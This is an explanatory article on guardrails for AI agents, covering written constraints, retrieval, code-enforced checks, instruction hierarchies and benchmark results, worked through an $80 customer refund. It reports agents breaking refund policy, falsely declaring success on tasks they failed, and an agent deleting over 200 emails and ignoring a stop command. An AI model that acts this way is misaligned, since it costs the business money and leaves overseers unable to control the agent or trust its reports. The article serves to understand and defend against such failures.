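# Constraint-based prompting and retrieval-augmented generation as guardrails on AI agents

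## What an AI agent is and what its guardrails are

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. In customer service, for example, companies use agents to look up orders, change account details and issue refunds. A guardrail is any computational measure meant to keep an agent's actions within set limits. Two kinds are common. In constraint-based prompting, a company writes explicit limits, conditions and required formats into the text that the model reads. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a set of records and adds what it finds to that text before the model answers or acts. Both methods change what the model reads, so neither can by itself stop an action that the model has already requested.

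The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* separates workflows, where programmers fix the order of steps in code, from agents, where the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. In a workflow that issues refunds, a programmer can put an approval step at a fixed place and know that every refund will pass through it. An agent can reach the refund tool through a series of steps that nobody planned, so a programmer who wants to check every refund has to attach the check to something every possible series shares, such as the tool itself.

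### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A customer-service agent has different tools but goes through the same steps.

Software outside the model first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the system prompt, which is the text a company places before every conversation to set the model's role and rules. It also contains the conversation so far and a description of each tool the model may use, including the tool's arguments. The prompt and the model's output must together fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can process at one step.

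The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something. A tool call is only text, so nothing in the company's systems changes until the surrounding software acts on it. When it does, the software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, whose next output can take the result into account. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn.

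When the user replies, the next prompt contains the whole history, including earlier tool calls. The prompt therefore grows with each reply, and past a certain length Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. By the time a customer asks for money, a lot of text may follow a rule near the top of the prompt.

The software around the model is usually called the harness. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write that its jobs include building prompts, handling credentials, managing approval gates, monitoring, and recovering from errors. They treat an agent as the combination of a model, a harness, an environment that the actions change, and the person or institution that delegates authority. On this view, whether a model is safe to use for refunds depends partly on what the harness lets it do, since a company can give broad credentials or none to any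 model, weak or strong.

### An $80 refund

Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that their headphones arrived broken and asks for the $80 back. The shop's rules require staff approval for refunds above $50. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives this $50 rule as an example of the constraints that commercial software has to respect.

On the first pass through the loop, the context window holds the system prompt with the rule in it, the customer's message, and descriptions of four tools for looking up an order, searching the shop's help articles, issuing a refund, and handing the conversation to a person. The model requests the order, and the software returns a record of $80 headphones delivered four days ago.

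On the second pass, the model reads this result and should hand the case to a member of staff and tell the customer that the refund is awaiting approval. But it could instead request an $80 refund through the refund tool, which will pay unless someone has programmed it not to. It could also refuse the customer, which doesn't break the $50 rule but is wrong if the headphones qualify for a refund. Or it could tell the customer that the money is on its way without having requested the refund.

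The bad payment is plausible. According to Digital Today, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. This is an anecdote, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Research tests of agents are set up in much the same way. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The company policy goes into the agent's system prompt, and the agent reads and changes a database through tools. The designers also programmed some of the restrictions into the tools, so the agent gets an error if it tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other restrictions exist only as text. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the agent enters the number of bags to charge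 for, and the booking tool doesn't check that number against the policy. Yao and colleagues left this freedom in on purpose, since agents in real companies have it too.

### Four places for a safeguard

The shop can act on the $80 refund at four points.

A guardrail can be a written constraint, such as the $50 rule stated in the prompt. It influences the model's choice but doesn't force it.

A guardrail can act through the records the agent retrieves. The agent's knowledge base, the documents and records it can search, might hold the current refund policy, the price paid and any earlier refund on the same order. Grounding means basing a statement or action on such records rather than on what the model learned in training. Even an agent that follows the approval rule perfectly needs good records. If the customer claims that the headphones cost $45 and the agent never looks up the order, it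 will conclude that no approval is necessary.

A guardrail can act between the tool call and the payment. It can be a code-enforced rule, where ordinary software compares the requested amount with 50 and refuses to continue without an approval. The shop can also have a second language model, called a verifier model, judge the request against the policy.

A guardrail can also involve a person, who approves a refund beforehand or audits it afterwards. Human oversight includes both, as well as monitoring an agent as it works and correcting what it does. Anthropic describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they run into an obstacle, and Yao and colleagues gave their agents a tool for transferring a customer to a human. What triggers the person's involvement makes a large difference. If the model has to request the transfer, human approval is only as reliable as the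 model's compliance with the written rule. If the software holds every payment above $50 until someone approves it, a person sees the case whatever the model does.

These methods were developed separately. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a search component to a text generator to answer questions from an index of Wikipedia, and showed that replacing the index updated what the system could answer. *ReAct* (2022) interleaved written reasoning with actions, an early form of the agent loop. In March 2023, OpenAI let developers set a model's style and task in a "system" message, though it acknowledged on its launch page, *GPT-4*, that "the adherence to the bounds is not perfect". Nvidia released its NeMo Guardrails toolkit as open-source software the next month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software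 to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). The toolkit sits between the user and the model and steers the conversation using rules that developers write in a special language. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, distinguished these programmable rules from the limits that training embeds in a model, and advised developers to use both where they could. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) covers NeMo Guardrails and another toolkit, Guardrails AI. The ready-made safety rules in NeMo Guardrails mostly inspected text for harmful content or unsupported claims, but an agent with a refund tool also needs limits on its actions.

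### Different ways to fail

An agent can make a wrong statement without taking a wrong action, and vice versa. It might tell the customer "your refund is on its way" and issue no refund, or pay the $80 without approval even though every sentence it wrote was true. Yao and colleagues score statements and actions separately, giving a 0 or 1 for whether the database ends in the correct state and another for whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. They multiply the two marks, so a run succeeds only if both are 1.

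Yao and colleagues point out that scoring the end state can miss policy violations, which are actions that break a company's rules, whether or not the task succeeds. An agent can issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still leave the database exactly as it should be. An agent that issues an $80 refund without asking staff also violates the policy, even if staff would have approved the refund and the end state is correct. Task success and rule-following therefore need separate measurements.

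The cause of a failure matters too. The model might overlook the $50 rule in a long conversation, or the customer might fake a note from the manager waiving it. Hong and colleagues use *safety* for protection against accidents and *security* for protection against an adversary, and they note that the $50 rule can fall under either, depending on the source of risk. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen et al., 2024) uses the terms differently, putting harmful outputs and the misuse of models under safety and keeping security for threats such as hacking, denial-of-service attacks and data breaches.

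For refunds, the division by cause is more useful because the two causes need different tests. A violation rate measured on ordinary customers doesn't reliably predict what happens when someone keeps rewording a request until one version works.

Guardrails also differ in whether they rule an action out or only make it less likely. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20% on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't rule violations out. Written constraints, retrieved records and verifier models also only make violations less likely, because each depends on a language model reading text correctly. The same is true of human reviewers, who can get tired or approve actions without checking them.

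A few lines of code in the refund tool can prevent the agent from paying out more than $50 through that tool without an approval on file, regardless of the model's output or the customer's messages. This guarantee covers only what the code checks. If it checks each refund separately, two $40 refunds on the same order will pass.

How much a company should care about this depends on how much damage a failure would do. Hong and colleagues have in mind firms that could be severely damaged by one leaked patient database or one irreversible transaction. For these firms, a low average failure rate is not very reassuring. A shop that occasionally pays out $80 by mistake can probably tolerate a low failure rate, as long as it stays low when customers start looking for weaknesses.

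### Success on every trial

Companies that deploy agents handle the same kinds of request thousands of times, and an average success rate can hide much inconsistency. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k separate trials, averaged across tasks. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate several versions and keep one that passes the tests, but it doesn't suit tasks like issuing refunds, where a shop can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

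To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. The tester then averages it over the tasks. With ten trials, nine successes and k = 4, there are 210 possible groups of four, of which 126 contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.60. Simply raising the observed rate to the fourth power would give 0.656, and on average that shortcut comes out too high when the number of trials is small.

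If an agent's true success rate is 90% on every task and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is about 43%. An agent that looks good on a single attempt would therefore fail at least once in four identical requests about a third of the time.

That calculation assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task and that repeated trials are independent. Suppose instead that an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average is again 90%, but its pass^4 is also 90%, because each task has the same result every time. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In the 2024 τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial and had a pass^8 just under 25%. Newer models have long since beaten those scores.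 With equal and independent chances, GPT-4o's pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have clustered on certain tasks. Clustered failures are easier for a company to handle, since it can find the requests that go wrong and send them to staff.

An agent can have a low pass^k without breaking any rules, because wrongly refusing a refund lowers the score just as making an unapproved payment does. The score measures consistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and the severity of failures. The paper also cautions that a more capable model is not automatically more reliable, so a company that upgrades the model behind its refund agent has to measure reliability again.

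## How a written constraint changes what an agent does

A written constraint reaches an agent as ordinary text in its prompt. *τ²-Bench* uses a template of only a few lines for its customer-service agents. It contains the model's role, a rule that each turn can be a message or a tool call but not both, and a request for valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data). The company's whole policy is then inserted between two tags, and nothing in the template connects it to the tools.

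### Seven kinds of written constraint

The software vendor Latitude sorts written constraints into boundaries (such as word limits and allowed topics), format, content, process, quality and style. These categories suit generated documents, but a refund agent's rules mostly concern actions, so a different division is more useful.

| Kind | Example | What a checker needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Handle only orders placed with this shop | The request and the action |
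| Prohibition | Never refund to a card that did not pay for the order | The call and the order record |
| Precondition | Exchange an order only if its status is "delivered" | The order's status at the time of the call |
| Required order of steps | Look up the order before issuing a refund | The sequence of calls |
| User confirmation | State the amount and get a "yes" before paying | The conversation before the call |
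| Output format | Write amounts in dollars with two decimals | The call alone |
| Missing information | If the order number is unknown, ask for it | The call and everything the agent had read |

The exchange rule comes from the simulated shop in τ-bench, and the other examples are illustrations.

The $50 rule is a precondition, since the agent may pay more than $50 once staff have approved it. Someone writing in a hurry could easily make it a prohibition ("never refund more than $50"), and the agent would turn away customers who are owed $80. The last kind of rule is easy to leave out because it only matters when the others can't be applied. For example, a precondition about an order's status doesn't settle what the agent should do when a customer gives no order number.

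### From text to probabilities

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses all the text in the context window to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A tool call is many tokens long, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The following example treats each action as a single choice to keep the arithmetic short.

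Suppose the model has read the $80 order and has only two options, "refund" with a score of 2 and "escalate" with a score of 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total:

P(refund) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

Without an approval rule in the prompt, the agent pays in 73% of such cases. Now the shop adds the rule, and the scores become 0 and 4:

P(refund) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁴) = 1 / (1 + 54.60) ≈ 0.018

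The scores are invented, but the formula works the same way with real ones. The probability of a refund depends only on the gap between the scores, which the rule has moved from 1 point in favour of the refund to 4 points against. Each further point divides the odds of a refund by about 2.7. No finite gap brings the probability to zero, because e raised to any finite number is positive. At 1.8%, a shop with 1,000 such requests should expect about 18 unapproved refunds. Reducing the probability to one in a million would require a gap of nearly 14 points.

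Developers can also have the software always pick the highest-scoring option, which here would mean escalating every time. That removes the randomness, but the scores still depend on the whole context. If a customer writes three angry messages or mentions that a manager already agreed, the scores change, and the refund may score highest.

The rule affects the scores through attention, which combines information from earlier tokens when the model processes a later one. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested this link by artificially increasing attention to a system prompt that asked two small Qwen models to answer only in French. The share of long outputs that were fully in French rose from 31% to 94% in the smaller model and from 84% to between 94% and 100% in the larger one. When the larger model was forced to keep writing to a fixed length, the intervention also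 increased the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction itself, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. In eight-turn conversations, the improvement was too small to tell from chance.

Answering in French is a much simpler rule than a refund policy, and these models are tiny by current standards. But the experiment changed only the attention, so the same sentence can evidently have a strong or weak effect depending on how much attention it receives.

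### Setting a probability to zero

Constrained decoding gives invalid tokens a probability of exactly zero. After the model scores each token, software works out which ones could come next in a valid output and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into zero probability. If a refund call must contain an eight-digit order number, the model can't put a letter in it, whatever the prompt contains.

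Developers can prevent an action by removing the tool it requires. Without a refund tool, for example, the model can still write text that looks like a refund request, but no software will act on it. Developers can also choose the tool for the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, mentions a setting that fixes which tool the model calls next.

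These methods control which calls are possible, but a well-formed call can still be wrong. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, had people read GPT-4o's conversations on τ-bench to find out why it failed. In one conversation, the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed although the order no longer had the status "delivered". A format check would not catch this mistake, because finding it requires comparing the call with the order record.

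The $50 rule has the same problem. A shop could cap the amount at $50 in the format, but the agent would then be unable to pay an $80 refund that staff had approved. Software could lift the cap once an approval is on file, but then ordinary code would be checking the approval, making the rule code-enforced. Removing the refund tool would block even the small refunds that the agent is supposed to handle.

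A strict format can cause an error. If every refund call has to include an eight-digit order number and the customer never gave one, a model that has begun the call must still write eight digits, and it will probably make them up. The format has to let the model ask the customer for the number instead of starting the call.

### Why models follow written rules

Pretraining, the first stage of training, only teaches a model to continue text. Given the sentence "refunds above $50 need approval", such a model might continue with more policy. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example conversations in which the responses follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, which often comes next, the model produces its own responses, a person or program grades them, and training makes the higher-graded ones more likely. This later training is why a sentence about approval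 can move the scores by several points in the softmax example.

Instruction tuning leaves open whose instructions the model should follow. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from a stranger. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking the sources, with system messages first, then user messages, then tool results, and training the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot told to sell cars should agree to a user's request to speak Spanish but refuse a request to sell a car for $1.

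Wallace and colleagues trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. GPT-3.5 Turbo became much harder to attack after this training, though it also refused some harmless requests.

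OpenAI has since added more ranks. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, the order runs from fixed "root" rules through system, developer and user instructions down to guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. OpenAI now reserves "system" for its own messages, so a shop's rules count as developer instructions, even though people still commonly call that text the system prompt.

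Under this ranking, the agent should apply the $50 rule even when a customer insists that it doesn't apply to them. If a shop keeps its refund policy in a knowledge base, the agent receives the policy as a tool result, which the model isn't supposed to obey unless a higher-ranked instruction gives it authority. The shop therefore needs a line in its prompt such as "follow the refund policy that the help search returns". When two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one takes precedence, so a rule that the shop adds halfway through a conversation can accidentally cancel an earlier one.

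Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write the principle as a procedure on sets. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the shop's rule leaves only the set of responses that don't pay the $80 without approval. If a customer asks for a reply in Spanish, the set narrows to the Spanish responses. If a customer demands immediate payment, no response in the set would meet that demand, so the procedure ignores it and leaves the set unchanged. Training makes the model's responses resemble the result of this procedure, but the model doesn't actually run it.

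Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as always including a certain word or never revealing a PIN. A second model generated conflicting lower-ranked messages and revised them until they worked, while a short program checked whether the response obeyed the higher-ranked rule. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of responses that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In general chat, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also used reinforcement learning, but required the model to reason, before answering, about whether the user's request conflicted with the system prompt.

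The ranks are coarse because privilege usually follows a few role labels that developers fix during training, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If a shop manager and a customer both write as "user", the labels don't distinguish them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a rank for settings specific to each user, which makes five ranks and ten pairs that the model has to order correctly.

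A label also doesn't settle what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email, returned by a tool, that is plain information in one conversation and an implied request to share confidential project details in another. Training doesn't always make models follow higher-priority instructions, either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to the user's request even when it conflicts with the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully follow the *Model Spec*. One reason it gives, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that no training process can cover every situation.

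The hierarchy also helps only when instructions conflict. A customer who asks for $80 without knowing about the $50 rule isn't contradicting anyone's instructions. If the agent pays anyway, it has failed to apply a rule, and a better ranking of sources may not prevent that.

### Rewriting a vague rule

"Be careful with refunds" is a rule that a shop might plausibly write. An agent that pays $80 after reading the order has arguably been careful, and so has one that escalates a $5 refund. A checkable version could be:

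> Before issuing a refund, look up the order. If you cannot find it, ask for the order number. Add the new amount to any earlier refunds on the order. If the total is above $50.00 and the order record shows no staff approval for that total, do not issue the refund, but hand the conversation to a member of staff and tell the customer that the refund is awaiting approval.

To write the new rule, the shop's staff have to decide things the vague rule left open, such as whether two $40 refunds on one order need approval. The new rule also specifies which record counts as proof of approval, so a customer's claim that someone approved the refund isn't enough.

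OpenAI tests its own rules by checking whether one reader can write a response to a realistic request that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. It says "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. The shop can run the same test by giving two employees the $80 case and asking each whether the agent's response was allowed. Latitude similarly recommends exact numbers over words like "some" or "few", but offers no measurements of how much this helps. Clear wording removes disagreement about what a rule means, but the model can still break the rule.

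*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small models that tend to repeat a tool call right after seeing it fail. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't reduce the repetition. The paper's explanation is that having the text of the failed call in the context makes the model more likely to produce the same call again. Deleting the failed step was worse, because it restored the context that had produced the failure. This is weak evidence against prohibitions in general, since small models repeating failed calls are quite different from an agent following a refund policy. It is still a reason to write down what the agent should do instead, as the refund rule above does.

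### Where to put a rule

The order of information in a prompt can matter because, in most language models, earlier tokens can't attend to later ones (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*). A model that reads the order record before the refund rule can't use the rule to pick out relevant details as it processes the record, although it can still use both when it chooses an action.

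The evidence conflicts on where in a list a rule should go. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models followed rules near the start of a list more reliably, but the Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with rules near the end. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between position and compliance in lists of ten. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reordering constraints changed performance by up to 25%. But in its own experiment with randomly shuffled lists of 2 to 12 constraints, position explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

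For a short list, moving the $50 rule from fourth place to first is therefore unlikely to achieve much, and on some models it could do harm. A shop would have to test this on the model it uses, and again when it changes models. These experiments varied a rule's place within a single prompt. In an agent's conversation, a refund request can also come twenty messages after the rule.

### Repeating a rule near the action

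Repeating an instruction is meant to keep its influence from fading over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) attributes this fading to attention that declines as the conversation grows. If the rule is repeated just before the agent decides on a refund, the new copy should receive more attention, and the model processes it with the customer's request and the order record already in context.

Leviathan and colleagues tested the simplest form of repetition, sending the entire prompt twice. Across seven models and several question-answering and maths tests, this improved results significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never made them significantly worse. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, repetition won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost 1, perhaps because models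 that reason often restate the question anyway. In *PARTREP* (2026), full repetition raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on two of the benchmarks. None of these tests measured whether a model obeys a policy.

*Drift No More?* (2025) describes a single example in which a small Llama model began to exceed its word limit in the second and third turns of a conversation, as conflicting style requests accumulated. When the original constraints were restated in the fourth turn, the model immediately complied again.

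The most relevant test, by Mishra and colleagues, used τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. Before the agent handled a request, a second model picked out the company rules that applied and added them as a checklist. The agent also received a record of the customer's earlier messages and a short list of suitable tools. With GPT-4o, average success on a single trial rose only from 51.4% with ordinary tool calling to 52.8%, and in the shop it fell slightly. Consistency improved more, with the pass^5 score, the chance of succeeding in all of five trials, 12.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calling, but still only about 43%. Since the agent received all three additions together, the comparison can't isolate the checklist's effect. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may gain less.

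A shop could put the reminder in the text that the order lookup returns, next to the $80 price, but in OpenAI's ranking that text has no authority of its own. A separate developer message after the customer's latest message would carry the same authority as the original rule. In either place, the reminder helps only when the model has lost track of the rule. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes the other case, "knows-but-violates", in which a model restates a rule accurately but still breaks it.

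## How often agents break written constraints, and why

An agent can break the $50 rule even when the customer is honest and the records are correct. Researchers have linked these failures to the number of rules in the prompt, the length of the conversation, the loss of older text, clashes between instructions, and pressure from the agent's own task. Their studies don't always separate these causes, because a long conversation usually contains more instructions.

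### Violations on AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on office work in simulated companies. A task might involve an inbox, a customer database and a calendar, and the agent has to find the right functions in each application while following the company's policies. The authors work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting such applications. A program grades only the final state of the data, not the agent's account of what it did. In April 2026, the best models scored below 10%.

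Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 tasks and nearly 12,000 automatic checks. The checks cover objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that already hold when the task starts and must still hold at the end, such as "no email has gone to the wrong team". The score is the share of objectives completed, but according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a task with any guardrail violation earns no credit.

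Every model tested at the launch of Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* broke guardrails, from an average of 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 48.6%, and completed 73% of the objectives, with an older Claude model taking over on about 18% of tasks. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led the leaderboard with a score of 79.3% and had completed 94% of the objectives.

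Comparing the two percentages gives a rough estimate of how many tasks included a violation. If agents complete the same share of objectives on tasks with and without violations, Claude Fable 5 broke a guardrail in about a third of its tasks (1 − 48.6/73) and Gemini 4 Neon in about a sixth (1 − 79.3/94). That is a big improvement in under five months, but a shop would not accept an agent that broke a rule in one task out of six.

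Some small, old models, such as Gemma 3 12B, average 0.00 violations on the same leaderboard. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails, because all of them are satisfied at the start. Similarly, a refund agent that refers every customer to a person would never break the $50 rule. A low violation count is therefore informative only alongside the share of work the agent completed.

The count includes failures to find or apply retrieved rules as well as ignored instructions. In a public example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to announce a closed deal to the right team. The routing policy is in an email that the agent has to find, and a spreadsheet lists both an old and a new tier for the customer. An agent that uses the old tier emails the wrong team and breaks a guardrail, even though it was trying to follow the policy. Such failures also matter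 on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where agents search a large knowledge base and the best score is 51.3%.

Zapier's own score is stricter because an agent must pass every check in a task. By early December 2026, the best result on customer-support tasks was 46%. Zapier also reports that in one analysis of earlier models, Opus declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A shop therefore can't rely on its agent's own report to determine whether the agent followed the refund policy.

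### Too many rules at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%, and the models tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews this and later work and notes that the reasoning model o3 was almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily.

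A 2026 repeat of this test is the best evidence that newer models comply far better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included all 500 words, so the testers enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 then included 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half the words when the list reached 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000 and refused some prompts, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter. Arize sells monitoring tools for AI systems and published this as a blog post, but it also retested three models from the original test and got similar results.

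GPT-5.5 did much worse in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, which tested 15 models on writing short texts under 1 to 12 rules. The rules included avoiding a certain letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs and making each sentence longer than the last, and a program checked every rule. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15, but with seven rules it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models were already satisfying every rule less than half the time at three rules or fewer.

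The two results are compatible because the tests differ in both the rules and the scoring. A model can easily include a required word and is unlikely to remove it by accident, but adding one sentence can break a sentence count it had already met. Arize reports the share of rules followed, while the other experiment also reports how often a model followed every rule. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, has only about a 50% chance of following 70 rules at once. A shop needs to know how often its agent follows every rule that applies to a particular refund, because an agent that looks up the order and confirms the amount but skips the approval has still broken the policy.

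In the 15-model experiment, the average success rate on a single rule was about 72%, and each added rule reduced the per-rule rate to 92.2% of its previous value. With eight rules, models followed about 41% of individual rules but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every model followed each rule independently 41% of the time, they would satisfy all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher because the average combines models of very different strength, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes. Formatting may also explain some of the weak results. Three models left out the required answer tags in more than a quarter of their responses, so the grading program had to process everything they had written.

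Compliance fell about twice as fast for rules that needed tracking throughout the text, such as exact paragraph counts, as for rules about words. It hardly fell for rules that required a single yes-or-no decision. By analogy, an agent should find it easier to check one refund against a $50 limit than to keep a running total of several refunds on the same order, though the experiment didn't test refunds. Asking the models to plan first didn't help. Letting them correct their answers, or giving them five attempts and keeping the best, raised the number of rules they could handle by only one or two.

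Longer lists of rules are even harder to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules on things like word counts, required and forbidden words, and opening lines. At 80 rules, no model followed every rule in any of its 160 attempts, whatever the format of the list. The five models included Claude Sonnet 5, so the result isn't limited to old models. At 160 rules, placing the rules in the system prompt rather than the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

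An agent's compliance depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. In Kutomanov's own experiment, each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. An agent with a 40-rule refund policy may make few mistakes if only two rules apply to most requests, but many more on the rare request that involves ten.

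Real agent prompts also contain rules that apply only under certain conditions. AgentIF, a test that Kutomanov describes, uses instructions from working agent applications, and the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of them. Models struggled most with rules with complex structures and with descriptions of how to use tools. A shop's refund policy has both, so its staff would do well to remove rules that never affect a decision, or have software add the rules for returns only when a customer asks to return something.

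### Rules far back in a long conversation

MMMT-IF, another test in Kutomanov's review, measured how well models follow earlier instructions over conversations of up to 20 turns. Three models answered questions about pictures while the user gradually added up to six requirements, such as a maximum sentence length, that applied until the end. On average, the models met 81% of the requirements on the first turn and 64% on the twentieth.

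By the twentieth turn, the models had more requirements to meet and more text to search. When the testers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, compliance rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Both versions had the same number of requirements, so a substantial part of the problem was finding and using instructions scattered through the conversation.

SEQUOR extended the conversation to 50 turns and used constraints from real chats. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. This suggests that length alone causes a modest loss and that length combined with many rules causes a much larger one. Replacing a constraint halfway through brought accuracy back to its initial level, but it then declined faster than before. SEQUOR used a language model to score answers, so the sizes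 of these drops are less certain than those from MMMT-IF, where a program checked each answer.

Both tests deal mainly with the form of answers. A model that starts writing overlong sentences at turn 40 may not start paying unapproved refunds then, because a request for money is a strong cue to look for rules about money. But an agent's context fills up with order records and search results as well as chat. A shop can measure the effect by placing the same $80 refund request at the second, twentieth and fiftieth turn and comparing how often the agent asks for approval.

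### Rules lost when the context is compressed

Codex and some other harnesses replace a long history with a shorter version, which is usually called compaction. A rule far back in the history can still influence the model a little, but it has no influence once the summary leaves it out. The model can't detect the omission from the text it reads.

Compaction reportedly caused a well-known case from February 2026. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* reports that Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, tested an agent called OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks, and it handled every situation as she expected. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to review the emails, suggest which to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved.

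The agent deleted and archived more than 200 emails. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to end the process. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes. She described the episode on X on February 23, in a thread that drew nearly 10 million views.

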